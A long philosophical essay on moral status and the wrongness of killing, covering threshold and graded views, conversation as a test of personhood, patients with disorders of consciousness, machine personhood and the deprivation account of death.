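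Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, says he isn't denying these differences. He thinks people construct status socially and ought, for moral reasons, to base it on the range property alone.

Taken too far, this would stop a teacher marking an essay. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, considers two ways of limiting it. Under the first, only the state has to treat people as opaque. Under the second, individuals must not inspect one another's basic capacities as agents, and the state must also ignore some less basic ones. The teacher may then judge the essay but not whether its author is competent to run her own life. Carter later argued, in *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect*, that refraining from judging people is appropriate only in some contexts, which he thinks are also the ones where we tend to favour treating people as equals.

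Carter captures something important about respect, since a doctor who adjusted her manners to each patient's intelligence would be treating some of them badly. But Arneson's and McMahan's questions about the line, though raised before Carter's first article appeared, apply to his account too. We have to know that Ben scores above 40 before we owe him this kind of respect. If we may look at Ann's score to exclude her, it is not obvious why we may not look at Ben's.

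Carter could say that most people show they are agents by what they do, so we don't need to measure anything. That is true of Clara and nearly everyone else, but Ben is so close to the line that only a measurement could tell us which side he is on. Also, suppose a murderer already knows everyone's scores. Looking at them may have been disrespectful, but we still need to know why killing Ben is as bad as killing Clara. If the answer is that we have good reason to maintain a practice of treating them as equals, their equality depends on that practice more than many people would like.

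### Differences in kind

A defender of the line could instead say that it marks a difference in kind. Water gets colder by degrees, but it is either frozen or not. A being that can judge something to be good may likewise differ in kind from one that merely prefers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making such judgements, even badly, is an important achievement that a being with only preferences lacks.

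On one version of this view, having the capacity to any degree is enough. Kirby uses length to show how such a property differs from a range property. We have to choose the figure of ten to classify things as longer than ten metres, but we don't have to choose a figure to say that something has a length. On this version, the test's cut-off would move from 40 to just above zero, and Ann, Ben and Clara would all have full moral status.

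Arneson imagined a creature with so little brain power that it sets a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the goal is to have lunch now. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, an article from 2025, uses this case against the view that any degree of a capacity like goal-setting gives equal status. The creature can set goals, so on that view killing it would be as wrong as killing an adult human. Few people believe this, and those who do would have to extend the same protection to many animals, which some of them might welcome.

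McMahan objects that self-awareness and reason develop gradually. If so, someone just above the line has only slightly more of a capacity that someone just below it also has. Supporters of a difference in kind can reply that a gradual process sometimes has a sudden result, as when cooling water freezes. But they would need evidence that a child's mind changes like this, and that the change happens at the point where her protection is supposed to begin.

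McMahan himself responds by drawing two lines. Conscious beings that clearly lack self-awareness, reason and autonomy fall below the lower line, and we may weigh their interests against one another. Everyone above the higher line has the same very strong protection. Between the lines, protection increases gradually with mental capacity, so a child doesn't suddenly acquire it. If the lines were at 20 and 60, Ben would have slightly more protection than Ann, and Clara more than either. Ann and Ben would no longer be far apart in status, but Ben would no longer be Clara's equal.

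The higher line is still awkward. Suppose the only way to save a large number of individuals who score 59 is to kill one person who scores 61. Their scores differ so little that it seems implausible that saving them could never justify killing her, however many there were. But she is supposed to have exactly the same protection as Clara, and McMahan thinks the line should rule out sacrificing someone above it for those below.

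### Why a vague line may not be enough

Philosophers often say that the threshold for protection is vague and that this is not a problem. Some men are clearly tall, even though no exact height makes a man tall. Rawls accepted that the minimum for moral personality was likely to be vague, and warned against confusing this vagueness with the claim that basic rights vary with ability.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* separates vagueness from arbitrariness. A line is vague if, for some scores, there is no fact about which side they fall on, however much we know about the people concerned. It is arbitrary if we lack a good enough reason to put it in one place rather than another. The article argues that a vague line can still be arbitrary. If the scores from 35 to 45 are unclear cases, we still need a reason why 35 is unclear and 34 is not. Vagueness is also more tolerable when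 less depends on it. A parent can tell a child to come home when it gets dark, but it would be alarming if a line that blurred determined whom one may kill.

Someone who believes in vague lines could answer that the unclear zone has unclear edges too, so there is no first unclear score. The article replies that a zone without edges would spread over the whole scale. That doesn't follow, because we can't say exactly where the unclear cases of tallness begin either, and a man of two metres is still clearly tall. The point about the stakes is harder to answer, since even a blurred line may give people who are almost alike enormously different protection.

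The article concludes that we need lines, but that crossing one should make only a moderate difference to a being's status. A large difference is justified only between beings that are far apart. Suppose the line is at 5 on a new scale, with a dolphin at 4, a three-year-old child at 6 and an adult at 10. Both the dolphin and the child are close to the line, so the child's interests should count only somewhat more than the dolphin's, perhaps twice as much. If the adult is the child's equal, her interests should also count only somewhat more than the dolphin's. We could put the adult far above the dolphin only if we also put her well above the child.

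So one cannot consistently believe both that all persons are equal and that they all rank far above every other animal. The article rejects the second belief. If that belief is false, people may not harm dolphins or apes for entertainment or modest medical improvements. Destroying these animals' habitats to expand farming would also often matter much more than most people now think.

The exact place of the line matters because every child who develops normally has to cross it, and this makes the argument more troubling. The conclusion is easier to escape if one denies that the child's protection depends on her present abilities. She and the dolphin then do not belong on the same scale, but her protection needs some other basis.

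### Kagan's graded view

In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), the American philosopher Shelly Kagan accepts the grading that Rawls and Carter try to avoid. He thinks any being with any autonomy has some rights, and that more autonomy brings stronger rights. In his view, an elephant's interests count for more than a lizard's comparable interests. He thinks a sharp cut-off would be unjustified, not just hard to place.

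In practice, however, he recommends sorting beings into a few levels. He thinks moral rules have to suit the people who will use them, and people cannot measure the mind of every individual they meet. A few broad levels are easier to learn and apply, and ordinary human beings can all be on the same one. Such levels have sharp cutoffs, but this is less of a problem for a practical rule. Most countries, for example, let people vote at 18, although a person's judgement does not change significantly on that birthday.

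The comparison with voting is only partly reassuring, because being killed is a far greater loss than waiting another year to vote. It also makes Ben's equality with Clara depend on our ignorance. If everyone's identity card showed a reliable score, one of the main reasons for putting them on the same level would disappear. Kagan could reply that officials would abuse the scores, and that most human beings differ little from one another compared with how much they differ from a lizard. Both points support a rule of equal treatment, but neither shows that killing Ben is in itself as wrong as killing Clara.

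McMahan calls a fully graded view, which would weight people's interests by their mental capacity, elitist and profoundly counterintuitive. He also sees a technical problem, since such weighting seems to require a scale with a maximum, and no one knows of an upper limit to human capacity. He fears that even if the view were true, people would distort it to "justify the unjustifiable".

McMahan finds it less repellent to grade people by virtue than by intellect. He asked his students whether to save a virtuous person or an unrepentant murderer of the same age who had already served his punishment and was no longer dangerous. They all chose the virtuous person. This suggests that when people feel that some lives have a stronger claim, they may be thinking of goodness more than cleverness. It doesn't establish that killing the murderer would be less wrong, because choosing whom to save is different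 from judging whom it is worse to kill.

### Beings above us

If protection increases with intelligence, there is no obvious reason for it to stop at the human level. A threshold view also allows for another threshold above ours. McMahan allows that aliens with much greater mental capacities than any human being might have even stronger protection, in which case what we call full moral status would not be the highest.

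In a 2009 article on human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other technology to improve people's abilities, the American philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted that enhancement would produce beings with a higher status than persons. In his view, this status depends on the ability to hold others accountable, and be accountable oneself, by giving and responding to reasons. Someone who does this more skilfully is still doing the same thing. He also thought nobody had described a new capacity that would stand above reason as reason stands above mere sentience. He was more worried that enhanced people would treat the rest of us badly.

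Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, replied in 2013 that we should not expect to be able to describe such a capacity, just as a mouse could not have described reason. He thought that because moral status rises from stones to sentient animals and from animals to persons, a still higher status was likely. He also thought it would be wrong to create beings with that status, because they might be justified in sacrificing us for their important purposes, as we think it can be permissible to sacrifice animals for ours.

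Two earlier steps are weak evidence for a third, and our failure to imagine it is not evidence either way. But Agar's example is uncomfortable for anyone who justifies killing pigs by pointing to our greater intelligence. Like the slaveholder, she can say that she relies on a line that pigs fall below and we do not, but a far cleverer being could say the same about a higher line that we fall below. Buchanan gives her the best reply. We could argue with this being and ask it to justify what it does to us, while a pig cannot ask us to justify anything. However, this reply protects only people who can argue, which leaves out babies.

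The British philosopher Thomas Douglas, also writing in 2013, thought Buchanan had ruled out neither a higher status nor the danger to ordinary people. The size of that danger would depend on how status rises with mental capacity. If it rises steadily, a being a thousand times as intelligent as Clara would rank far above her. If it levels off, that being might rank only slightly above her, and Clara only slightly above Ben.

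Douglas offered a different answer to the objection against creating such beings. Their existence might make it permissible to harm ordinary people in more circumstances, but the beings themselves would have stronger protection, so the overall distribution of protection need not be worse. This is a reasonable point about the distribution, but it is unlikely to satisfy a person who was safe before these beings existed and whom it is now permissible to kill for their benefit.

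## The ability to hold a conversation

We could argue with a being far cleverer than ourselves, but a pig can't argue with us. Many people have thought that this marks a moral difference between humans and animals. Conversation is an attractive test because anyone can ask a question and listen for an answer, whereas nobody can see self-awareness. But people who rightly take talking as evidence of a mind may mistakenly come to treat it as the criterion for deciding which minds to protect.

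### Parrots, partridges and machines

The Stoics, a school of philosophers founded in Athens around 300 BC, distinguished uttered speech from inner reason, the thinking that speech expresses. Parrots and crows can produce words, so the Stoics held that humans differ from animals in having inner reason. The Roman scholar Varro reports that Chrysippus, the school's third head, thought that ravens and children just starting to talk only seem to speak. Chrysippus also held that we owe animals no justice, because they are too unlike us.

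Porphyry, a philosopher of the third century AD, attacked this view in *On Abstinence from Killing Animals*. He granted for the sake of argument that justice covers only rational beings, but claimed that animals have both spoken and inner reason. He argued that our inability to understand animals' calls doesn't show that they have no language, since Greeks can't understand Scythian either and don't conclude that Scythians have none. He had kept a tame partridge at Carthage that answered when he spoke to it and stayed quiet when he was silent. He thought animals also have inner reason, though less of it than we do.

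Porphyry's comparison of animal sounds to Scythian is weaker than he thought, because a Greek could learn to hold a conversation in Scythian, and nobody has learned to hold one with a partridge. But he also made a point that doesn't depend on animal language. He said that many people live by their senses alone and behave more savagely than any beast, yet we think justice protects them and not the ox that ploughs our fields. This resembles the later argument from marginal cases.

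René Descartes proposed conversation as a practical test in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He imagined a machine in human form that spoke when touched, perhaps asking what someone wanted or crying out that it was hurt. He thought no machine could arrange its words in enough ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. He thought animals failed the same test, and not because of their mouths. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but never show that they are thinking what they say, while people born deaf and mute invent signs.

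In letters to the English philosopher Henry More in 1649, Descartes called speech the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body. He admitted he couldn't prove that animals have no thoughts, since nobody can see into their hearts. But he remarked that his opinion cleared people of any suspicion of crime when they ate or killed animals. He also told More that he credited infants with minds only because he saw that they have the same nature as adults.

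So even Descartes did not rely on conversation alone. He inferred that infants, who cannot talk, have minds from what they have in common with beings that do. A dog's defender can use the same kind of inference, since dogs share with us much of the brain and most of the behaviour that goes with pain. Descartes could reply that dogs never grow up to speak. This suggests that their minds are different from ours, but it is a poor reason to think they have none.

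### Bentham's footnote

The most famous rejection of the speech test is a footnote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism. Bentham hoped that people would one day see the number of an animal's legs as no better a reason for tormenting it than the colour of a man's skin is for tormenting him. He then considered whether reason or "the faculty of discourse" could mark the line instead. He rejected both because a grown horse or dog is more rational, and easier to converse with, than a baby of a day, a week or a month. He added that even if this were false, it would make no difference, because the question is whether animals can suffer.

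These are two separate objections. The comparison with the baby is a counterexample that works only because babies can't talk from birth. The remark about suffering would hold even if they could, because being unable to describe a burn doesn't make it hurt less.

People who quote the footnote often leave out its earlier part, in which Bentham allows us to kill animals for food. He says we are better off for eating them and they are "never the worse", because they do not spend years dreading death as we do, and a butcher can kill them more quickly and less painfully than nature would. He objected to tormenting animals, and nothing in the footnote rules out killing them painlessly.

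Bentham's claim that animals are never the worse for being killed, because they don't anticipate death, is doubtful. A healthy calf that is killed loses years of grazing, whether or not it expected them. His reasoning also applies to a month-old baby, who doesn't dread death either. Bentham recognised this when he argued for milder punishment of desperate mothers who killed their newborns. He wrote that infanticide could not disturb even the most timid imagination, because anyone old enough to fear it is too old to be a victim. Replacing "Can they talk?" with "Can they suffer?" therefore brings babies and animals into morality, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with killing them painlessly.

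### Frey's argument from language

The American philosopher R. G. Frey tried to show that language matters after all, because without it a being has no interests for us to harm. His argument, in *Interests and Rights* (1980), runs roughly as follows:

1. A being has moral rights only if it has interests.
2. Having interests involves wanting things. A tractor needs oil, but it has no interest in getting any.
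3. A being can want something only if it has beliefs.
4. To believe something is to believe that a sentence is true.
5. Animals have no language, so they cannot believe that a sentence is true.
6. So animals have no beliefs, wants, interests or rights.

Frey's example was a book collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible. The collector wants one because he believes he doesn't have one, and Frey took this to mean that the collector believes the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true.

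The account suits collectors better than dogs. Another American philosopher, Norman Malcolm, described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Donald Davidson, who also held that belief requires language, asked whether the dog then thinks the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, if that tree happens to be the oak. Nothing the dog does seems to settle the question. This shows that our sentences don't describe the dog's thought exactly, but a thought can exist even if our sentences describe it badly. A toddler who points at the oak may not have our concept of an oak either.

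Human beliefs are also a problem for step 4. A German and an Englishwoman can both believe that it is raining even if there is no sentence they both understand. And if believing something always means believing that a sentence is true, then believing that "It is raining" is true means believing that a further sentence is true, and so on without end. Tom Regan, an American defender of animal rights, pointed out that on Frey's view a child could never learn to talk. To learn the word "ball", she has to realise, before she has the words, that her father means the round thing and not his hand.

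Like animals and infants, some adults have no language. In the 1970s Susan Schaller, a sign-language interpreter in Los Angeles, met a deaf 27-year-old man who had never learned a spoken or signed language. She calls him Ildefonso. When he understood that things have names, he wept, and then demanded the sign for one thing after another. It is hard to describe this without saying that he wanted something, and he could not have learned to want it from sentences.

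Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all ability to produce or understand language after a brain injury, can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems and work out what another person believes, according to a 2016 review of studies by Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley. This shows that such thinking can continue without language, though it might not develop without it, since these people had language before their injuries. Losing speech is therefore weak evidence that someone has lost her mind.

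Frey's argument implies that newborn babies, like animals, have no rights. He accepted a similar conclusion in later work, where he based the value of a life on how rich it is and argued that anyone who defends painful experiments on animals must be willing to consider them on humans whose lives are less rich. He didn't welcome this conclusion, but he saw no consistent way to avoid it.

### Who belongs to the conversation

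Those who can talk could decide together whom to protect, without requiring that every being they protect can talk. Häyry (2016), in *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies*, argues that philosophers already do something like this, although they present their conclusions as facts about who has moral worth.

Häyry's evidence comes from the dispute between Kittay and McMahan. Kittay bases a disabled child's status on her relationships with other people. But some people care for their pets as members of the family, nurse them when they are ill and mourn them when they die, and Kittay doesn't give pets the same status. Häyry infers that she begins with the conviction that all human beings must be included and all animals left out, and then chooses the relationships that fit. He finds that McMahan does something similar with newborns. By McMahan's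 measure, a newborn's stake in its future is hardly greater than that of a fetus just before birth, yet he wants infanticide to be worse than abortion. He therefore points out that other people can take over the care of a baby once it is outside its mother's body. This is a fact about the baby's circumstances, and McMahan disregards such facts when he discusses people with severe cognitive disabilities.

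Häyry proposes treating both theories as contributions to a negotiation about the limits of humanity and looking for the convictions that neither side can give up. He hopes the discussion will include more and more beings, perhaps by following Kittay on disabled people and McMahan on animals.

This is a shrewd account of how people argue, but it doesn't establish whom they ought to include. If discussion determined who has moral status, a society that talked the matter over and decided to exclude psychiatric patients would have made no mistake about them. If the society could be mistaken, the patients' status must come from something other than the discussion. The people whose status is in question also usually can't take part and depend on others to speak for them, so the man nobody cares about is a hard case here too.

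The American philosopher Richard Rorty suggested in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979) that conversation influences our sympathies in a less deliberate way. He thought we say that babies and attractive animals have feelings because they look human enough for us to imagine them talking. Pigs do much better than koalas on intelligence tests, but a pig's face is the wrong shape for the expressions that accompany conversation. He thought this was why we send pigs to slaughter without a qualm but form societies to protect koalas.

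Rorty may well be right about the koalas, and his suggestion would also help explain why so few people are troubled by how fish die. He doubted that our sympathies have any deeper justification. But most of us feel that we have made a mistake once we learn that we have been ignoring an animal's pain because of the shape of its face. We would not feel this if moral concern rested only on imagined conversation.

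### Patients who cannot answer

In 1995 a stroke left Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of the French magazine *Elle*, able to move little except his left eyelid. He dictated a book by blinking when a helper reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. He couldn't hold a conversation until a speech therapist introduced this method, so if conversation were necessary for protection, he would have had no right not to be killed before then.

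Some patients can't even blink on request. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) recalls a 2006 case report about a woman whom doctors had diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, awake but unaware. When researchers put her in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her house, they could not tell her brain activity from that of healthy volunteers. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues described a man with a similar diagnosis who correctly answered yes-or-no questions about his family by imagining tennis for one answer and his home for the other.

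In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) looked for such patients at six centres. Trained staff first gave 353 adults with severe brain injuries a bedside examination. The researchers then gave them similar tasks while recording their brain activity with functional MRI, which follows blood flow, EEG, which picks up electrical signals through the scalp, or both. Of the 241 patients who had not responded to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) responded on at least one of the brain tests.

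We can't conclude from this that a quarter of all people in a vegetative state follow what we say without showing it. A little over half of the 60 had already shown some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The patients had also reached specialised hospitals, many of them months after their injuries. The proportion who responded ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another.

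The brain tests also miss some people who can follow commands. Of another 112 patients in the study who could do so at the bedside, 69 showed no response on the brain tests. The tasks may be harder than bedside commands, because a patient has to remember the instruction and concentrate on it for minutes. Hawkins mentions a woman who failed one of these tests and later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

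The opposite mistake is to find a response when there is none. In a November 2026 preprint, *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues rebuilt ten published methods of detecting a response to commands in an EEG. They ran them on recordings from patients who had received no commands, so every positive result was false. Seven methods found a response in 0 to 7 per cent of patients. The other three found one in 14, 22 and 23 per cent, and did about as badly on 730 new patients.

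Each of the three methods had a different weakness. One treated measurements taken during the same command as independent, which made chance patterns look significant. Another searched through many settings and moments for the best result, and the third had a lenient pass mark. Repeating a test made a false positive more likely. With the lenient method, 14 per cent of patients had a positive result after one run, and 63 per cent had at least one after seven.

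These rates are uncomfortably close to the 25 per cent that Bodien and colleagues reported. Some of their centres also compared the strength of brain waves at each electrode, which resembles the method that did worst in the preprint, so a few of their 60 patients may not have responded at all. But one can't subtract these rates from the 25 per cent, because Gorenshtein and colleagues reconstructed most of the methods from published descriptions. They say their results do not show that patients in the original studies were false positives. Their work also doesn't apply to the 11 of the 60 patients who had only an MRI. All three methods also detected genuine responses, and a correction to one of them reduced its false positives to under 1 per cent in new patients.

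If a doctor tells a family, on the basis of a single EEG, that their son is aware, the preprint gives them good reason to ask how often the same analysis gives a positive result when nobody has said anything, and how many attempts it took to get this one. It gives them no reason to conclude that he is unaware, since the tests can miss awareness as well as falsely detect it. The preprint also doesn't support making conversation a necessary condition for protection. One aware patient who can't respond is enough to refute that condition, and the woman who later described her failed test seems to have been such a patient.

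A defender of the conversation test could say that such patients do have the ability, because they could use it with a good enough scanner. But then the ability is something inside the patient that other people may never observe, much like the Stoics' inner reason. The defender is now treating conversation as evidence of this inner ability rather than as the test itself.

Hawkins supports what the philosopher Matthew Braddock calls "precautionary personhood", the view that without reliable evidence we should assume an unresponsive patient is conscious, because denying a conscious person her status is a worse mistake than granting it to someone who is unconscious. This is plausible as a rule against killing and neglect, and talking to a patient or treating her for pain takes little effort. But the rule doesn't settle every decision about her treatment. A conscious patient may be frightened,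 lonely or in pain, so the assumption gives doctors more reason to find out what she would have wanted, but not always a reason to prolong her life.

### The Sagamihara killings

On 26 July 2016 Satoshi Uematsu entered a home for people with intellectual disabilities in Sagamihara, near Tokyo, where he had once worked, stabbed 19 residents to death and injured 26 other people. Earlier that year he had taken a letter to the residence of the speaker of Japan's lower house, proposing that the state allow the killing of people with severe disabilities. According to news coverage of his trial in Yokohama in 2020, he made staff go round the building with him, asked whether residents could speak and attacked those he thought could not communicate. His lawyers argued that cannabis had left him mentally incompetent. The court found him fully responsible and sentenced him to death.

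The court kept most of the victims anonymous to protect their families. The mother of a 19-year-old victim released her daughter's first name, Miho, because she wanted to leave proof that Miho had lived.

A view isn't false because a murderer held it, and philosophers who base moral status on mental capacities would condemn these killings too. But Uematsu's reported question would have been a bad test of anyone's mind, because at most it could show whether a resident used words. Many people with profound disabilities use none, and still show whom they love and what they fear through their faces, sounds and movements. Learning to understand them can take a relative or carer years, and a stranger who can't understand them may attribute his own failure to them.

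### Machines that pass for people

Descartes was wrong about machines. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this game with several systems in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), using five-minute conversations. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knows internet slang, the interrogators chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real people.

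Results depend on the rules of the test. Also in 2025, Sharon Temtsin and colleagues published *The Imitation Game According to Turing*, a study that followed Turing's instructions more closely and set no time limit. All but one of the participants identified the machine. But the study tested GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, so its result is weak evidence of what newer systems could do.

Without the instruction to play a character, interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment chose GPT-4.5 as the human only 36 per cent of the time. This result matters more for moral status than the winning score. A page or so of directions roughly doubled the system's success, and nobody would say that it doubled the moral reasons against deleting the system. The game partly measures skill at pretending, and a person who is bad at pretending is no less protected.

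### A choice between a patient and a machine

If the ability to converse were enough for protection, destroying a machine that converses as well as we do would be as wrong as killing a human being. *The Turing Triage Test*, by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, describes a case that tests whether we believe this. A fire cuts a hospital's power, and the senior medical officer can keep only one of two patients on life support. She chooses, and the choice may haunt her for years. Then the batteries of the hospital's diagnostic computer begin to fail. The computer, which can pass for a human being in conversation, begs her to keep it running. She can do so only by letting the remaining patient die, but if she switches the computer off, its circuits will fuse and it will never work again.

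Sparrow proposed in 2004 that machines will have the moral status of persons when this second choice is a dilemma of the same kind as the first. In *Can machines be people?*, Sparrow (2012) explains that a reasonable person would have to find the choice a real dilemma, so a machine doesn't pass merely because some eccentric would save it. He thinks of the case more as a way of working out what it would mean to call a machine a person than as an experiment that anyone should run.

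Sparrow uses the case to attack the view that persons are beings with certain mental capacities, such as self-awareness and long-term plans. If that view is right, he argues, a machine could one day have more of these capacities than any human being. The choice might be difficult for a few years, but after that we would always have to save the machine. He expects readers to find this unacceptable and so to reject the view.

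The argument works better against a scalar view than against a threshold view, which would give the patient and a machine with ten times the patient's capacities the same status. It also concerns whom to save, not whom we may kill. The medical officer might save the patient because the patient's family is waiting in the corridor, and still think it would be wrong to destroy the computer when there is no need to choose between them.

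Sparrow's own view draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein and the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. He holds that our concept of a person depends on responses such as remorse, grief and sympathy, and that these make sense only towards creatures with living, expressive faces and bodies. He imagines a machine that looks like a filing cabinet covered in lights. Its engineer tells us that one pattern of lights means pain and another pleasure, and we treat the machine accordingly. Later she says she was reading the wrong manual. After that, Sparrow says, we can never be sure what the machine feels, or whether it feels anything. He thinks the same doubt would undermine our sympathy for a robot with a lifelike face as soon as we learned that someone had made it.

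But some patients are in much the same position as the cabinet. A man who can't move his face or body has no expressions for us to respond to, and what we know of his mind may come from an EEG and a method of reading it that could turn out to be wrong. Nobody concludes that he has no inner life. Sparrow can answer that we already know what sort of creature the man is, so we don't start from doubt. That seems right, and it is a good reason to trust machines less than patients. But it shows only that we would find it very hard to tell whether a machine was suffering, not that a machine couldn't suffer.

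### Judging by behaviour

The Irish philosopher John Danaher thinks this difficulty should make us more generous to machines. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), he defends what he calls ethical behaviourism, the view that if a robot consistently behaves in roughly the same way as a being that we agree has significant moral status, we should give the robot the same status. He argues that behaviour is the best evidence we ever have of another mind, not that minds consist of behaviour. We can't look inside our friends' minds, so he thinks it would be unfair to demand that kind of proof from a robot. He treats such behaviour as sufficient for moral status, not necessary, so his view doesn't deny that status to patients who can't behave in any way at all.

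The same behaviour can be good evidence in one case and poor evidence in another. When a child says that her tooth hurts, the most likely explanation is that it does. But a language model has learned from a large amount of human writing, including many descriptions of toothache, so it would produce convincing sentences about pain whether or not it felt any. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. Chrysippus's ravens are a simple example of it, because they had learned their words from people who meant them.

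Danaher could reply that children also learn to talk by copying adults. But a child learns the word "pain" for something that already makes her cry, so we have evidence of the pain before she has the word. With a chatbot the words come first, and so far we have little other evidence. A robot also couldn't meet Danaher's condition with a five-minute chat, since the condition covers how it behaves over time and in many situations. As the similarities accumulate, it becomes harder to explain them all as imitation.

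Butlin and Lappas (2025) report in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* that the philosopher David Chalmers considered four kinds of evidence that language models are conscious. The models sometimes say they are conscious, they seem conscious to some users, they converse impressively, and they have a degree of general intelligence. In 2023 Chalmers thought that none of this was yet strong evidence, although he put the chance of conscious successors to these models within a decade at 25 per cent or more. Butlin and Lappas expect companies to build systems that seem convincingly conscious, whether or not any of them are. They worry that people might cause suffering to huge numbers of conscious machines, or neglect human beings for the sake of machines that feel nothing.

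A better interview might help. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, recommends a test devised by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner, in which an examiner asks a machine about ideas that seem hard to grasp without being conscious, such as whether it could survive the destruction of its body, or whether two people who both say "red" might see different colours. The machine's makers would have to keep writing about these ideas out of its training so that it couldn't repeat what others have written. Today's chatbots have already been trained on most of it. DeGrazia also points out that human infants and conscious animals would fail the interview, so it could only provide evidence for a machine's consciousness, not against it.

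### Persons who feel nothing

DeGrazia thinks all and only sentient beings have moral status, so for him an interview matters only as a way of finding out whether a machine is sentient. He imagines a machine that is conscious and pursues aims but finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant and doesn't care whether it succeeds. He concludes that we could owe it nothing, because nothing we did to it could be good or bad for it. He considers the objection that an angel without feelings might still want to do what is right, and that we would harm the angel by stopping it. DeGrazia replies that an angel that cared would tend to be frustrated and so would be sentient after all, while one that really didn't care would have nothing to lose.

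Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, disagree. They start from the two moral powers that Rawls, in his later work, requires of a person: a sense of justice and an idea of a good life. They argue that neither power requires sentience, and that a machine with both would be a person even if it felt nothing. Wanting something, for example, might mean being disposed to feel pleasure on getting it, or only being disposed to bring it about. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that people with different philosophical beliefs could all accept, so Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it should not include a disputed theory of desire.

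This view comes closer than any other modern one to explaining why conversation might matter in itself. On this view, respecting someone means being ready to justify one's actions to her in terms she could reasonably accept. A sense of justice enables a person to offer such justifications, and an idea of a good life gives her something at stake, so that others owe justifications to her. But fluent talk is not enough. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think current systems lack both a sense of justice and an idea of a good life, and won't acquire them just by improving. Someone would have to design a system with lasting commitments that it could revise and act on. A chatbot doesn't have an idea of a good life if it defends one set of values in the morning and the opposite set in the afternoon because a user asked it to.

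They also object that describing human beings only as creatures with pleasant and unpleasant experiences leaves out most of what we owe one another. This is a fair criticism of a theory that reduces ethics to comfort, but DeGrazia's theory doesn't. He thinks a being matters morally because it is sentient, and that it may have stronger rights if it also sees its life as a story. They do disagree with him about a machine that has plans and principles but no feelings. DeGrazia's question about the angel is difficult to answer here, because it is hard to see for whose sake we would spare a machine that doesn't mind what happens to it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could answer that a woman who has spent her life on a cause has a claim to finish her work that doesn't depend on how finishing it would feel. But she also minds whether she finishes it, and their machine, by definition, would feel nothing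 about finishing its own work.

Even if such a machine were a person, we would not yet know what counts as killing it. People have always made rules against killing on the assumption that a victim has one body and can't come back. But someone could switch the machine off for a year and then restart it with its commitments intact, or delete it while an exact copy kept running in another building. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think artificial persons should simply have the same rights as human ones, partly because the conditions for their continued existence would be so different.

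## Old age, dementia and terminal illness

Killing someone may be wrong because she loses everything the rest of her life would have contained. If so, killing her is wrong whether or not she is clever, talkative or useful. But a man of 90 has far less life ahead of him than a woman of 25, and a patient with a few weeks to live has almost none. Even philosophers who give no weight to intelligence may therefore struggle to explain why killing old or dying people is as wrong as killing the young.

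### The loss of a future

According to the deprivation account, death is bad for someone when, and because, it takes good life from them. Susanne Burri's doctoral thesis defends this account against two challenges inspired by Epicurus, the Greek philosopher who held that death is nothing to us because we are not dead while we exist and no longer exist once we are dead. The usual answer is that something can be bad for a person without being unpleasant. If a letter offering a woman the job she always wanted gets lost in the post, and she never learns of it, she feels nothing, but her life goes worse than it would have done. Death is bad by the same kind of comparison, although the woman, unlike someone who has died, still exists to live the worse life.

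The account fits how people talk about deaths. We call a child's death from meningitis a tragedy, but say that a woman who died in her sleep at 96 had a good run. It also allows that death may not harm someone who had only agony ahead.

In 1989 the American philosopher Don Marquis used a similar idea to explain why killing is wrong, in an article against abortion. He assumed that killing an ordinary adult is wrong, and argued that it is wrong mainly because the victim loses all the experiences, projects and enjoyments that would have made up her future, including those she would only later have come to value. He called this a "future like ours". He rejected the explanation that killing brutalises the killer, because it does so only if killing is already hideous, and the explanation that it grieves the victim's friends, because it is also wrong to kill a hermit. As evidence for his own view,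 he pointed out that people dying of cancer or AIDS think the loss of their future is what makes an early death so bad for them.

A newborn has a future like ours, so Marquis can explain directly why killing her is wrong, which Tooley and Singer can't. Most fetuses have such a future too, and he inferred that abortion is nearly always seriously wrong. He left open whether some animals have one.

But a dying patient seems to have no future like ours, and it is still wrong to kill him if he wants to live. The bioethicist Carson Strong raised this objection to Marquis's account in 2008, along with a similar one about people with severe and permanent cognitive impairments. Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Abortion* that Strong's examples fail however one interprets a "valuable future". If a future is valuable because the person wants it, for example, then a man who wants to spend his last fortnight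 listening to Schubert has one. Marquis replied in *Strong's objections to the future of value account* that "future of value" and "future like ours" amount to the same thing once clarified. Di Nucci then objected in *Broadening the future of value account of the wrongness of killing* that Marquis's reading was too narrow, because it violated basic principles of equality and allowed some of the killing Marquis had set out to condemn.

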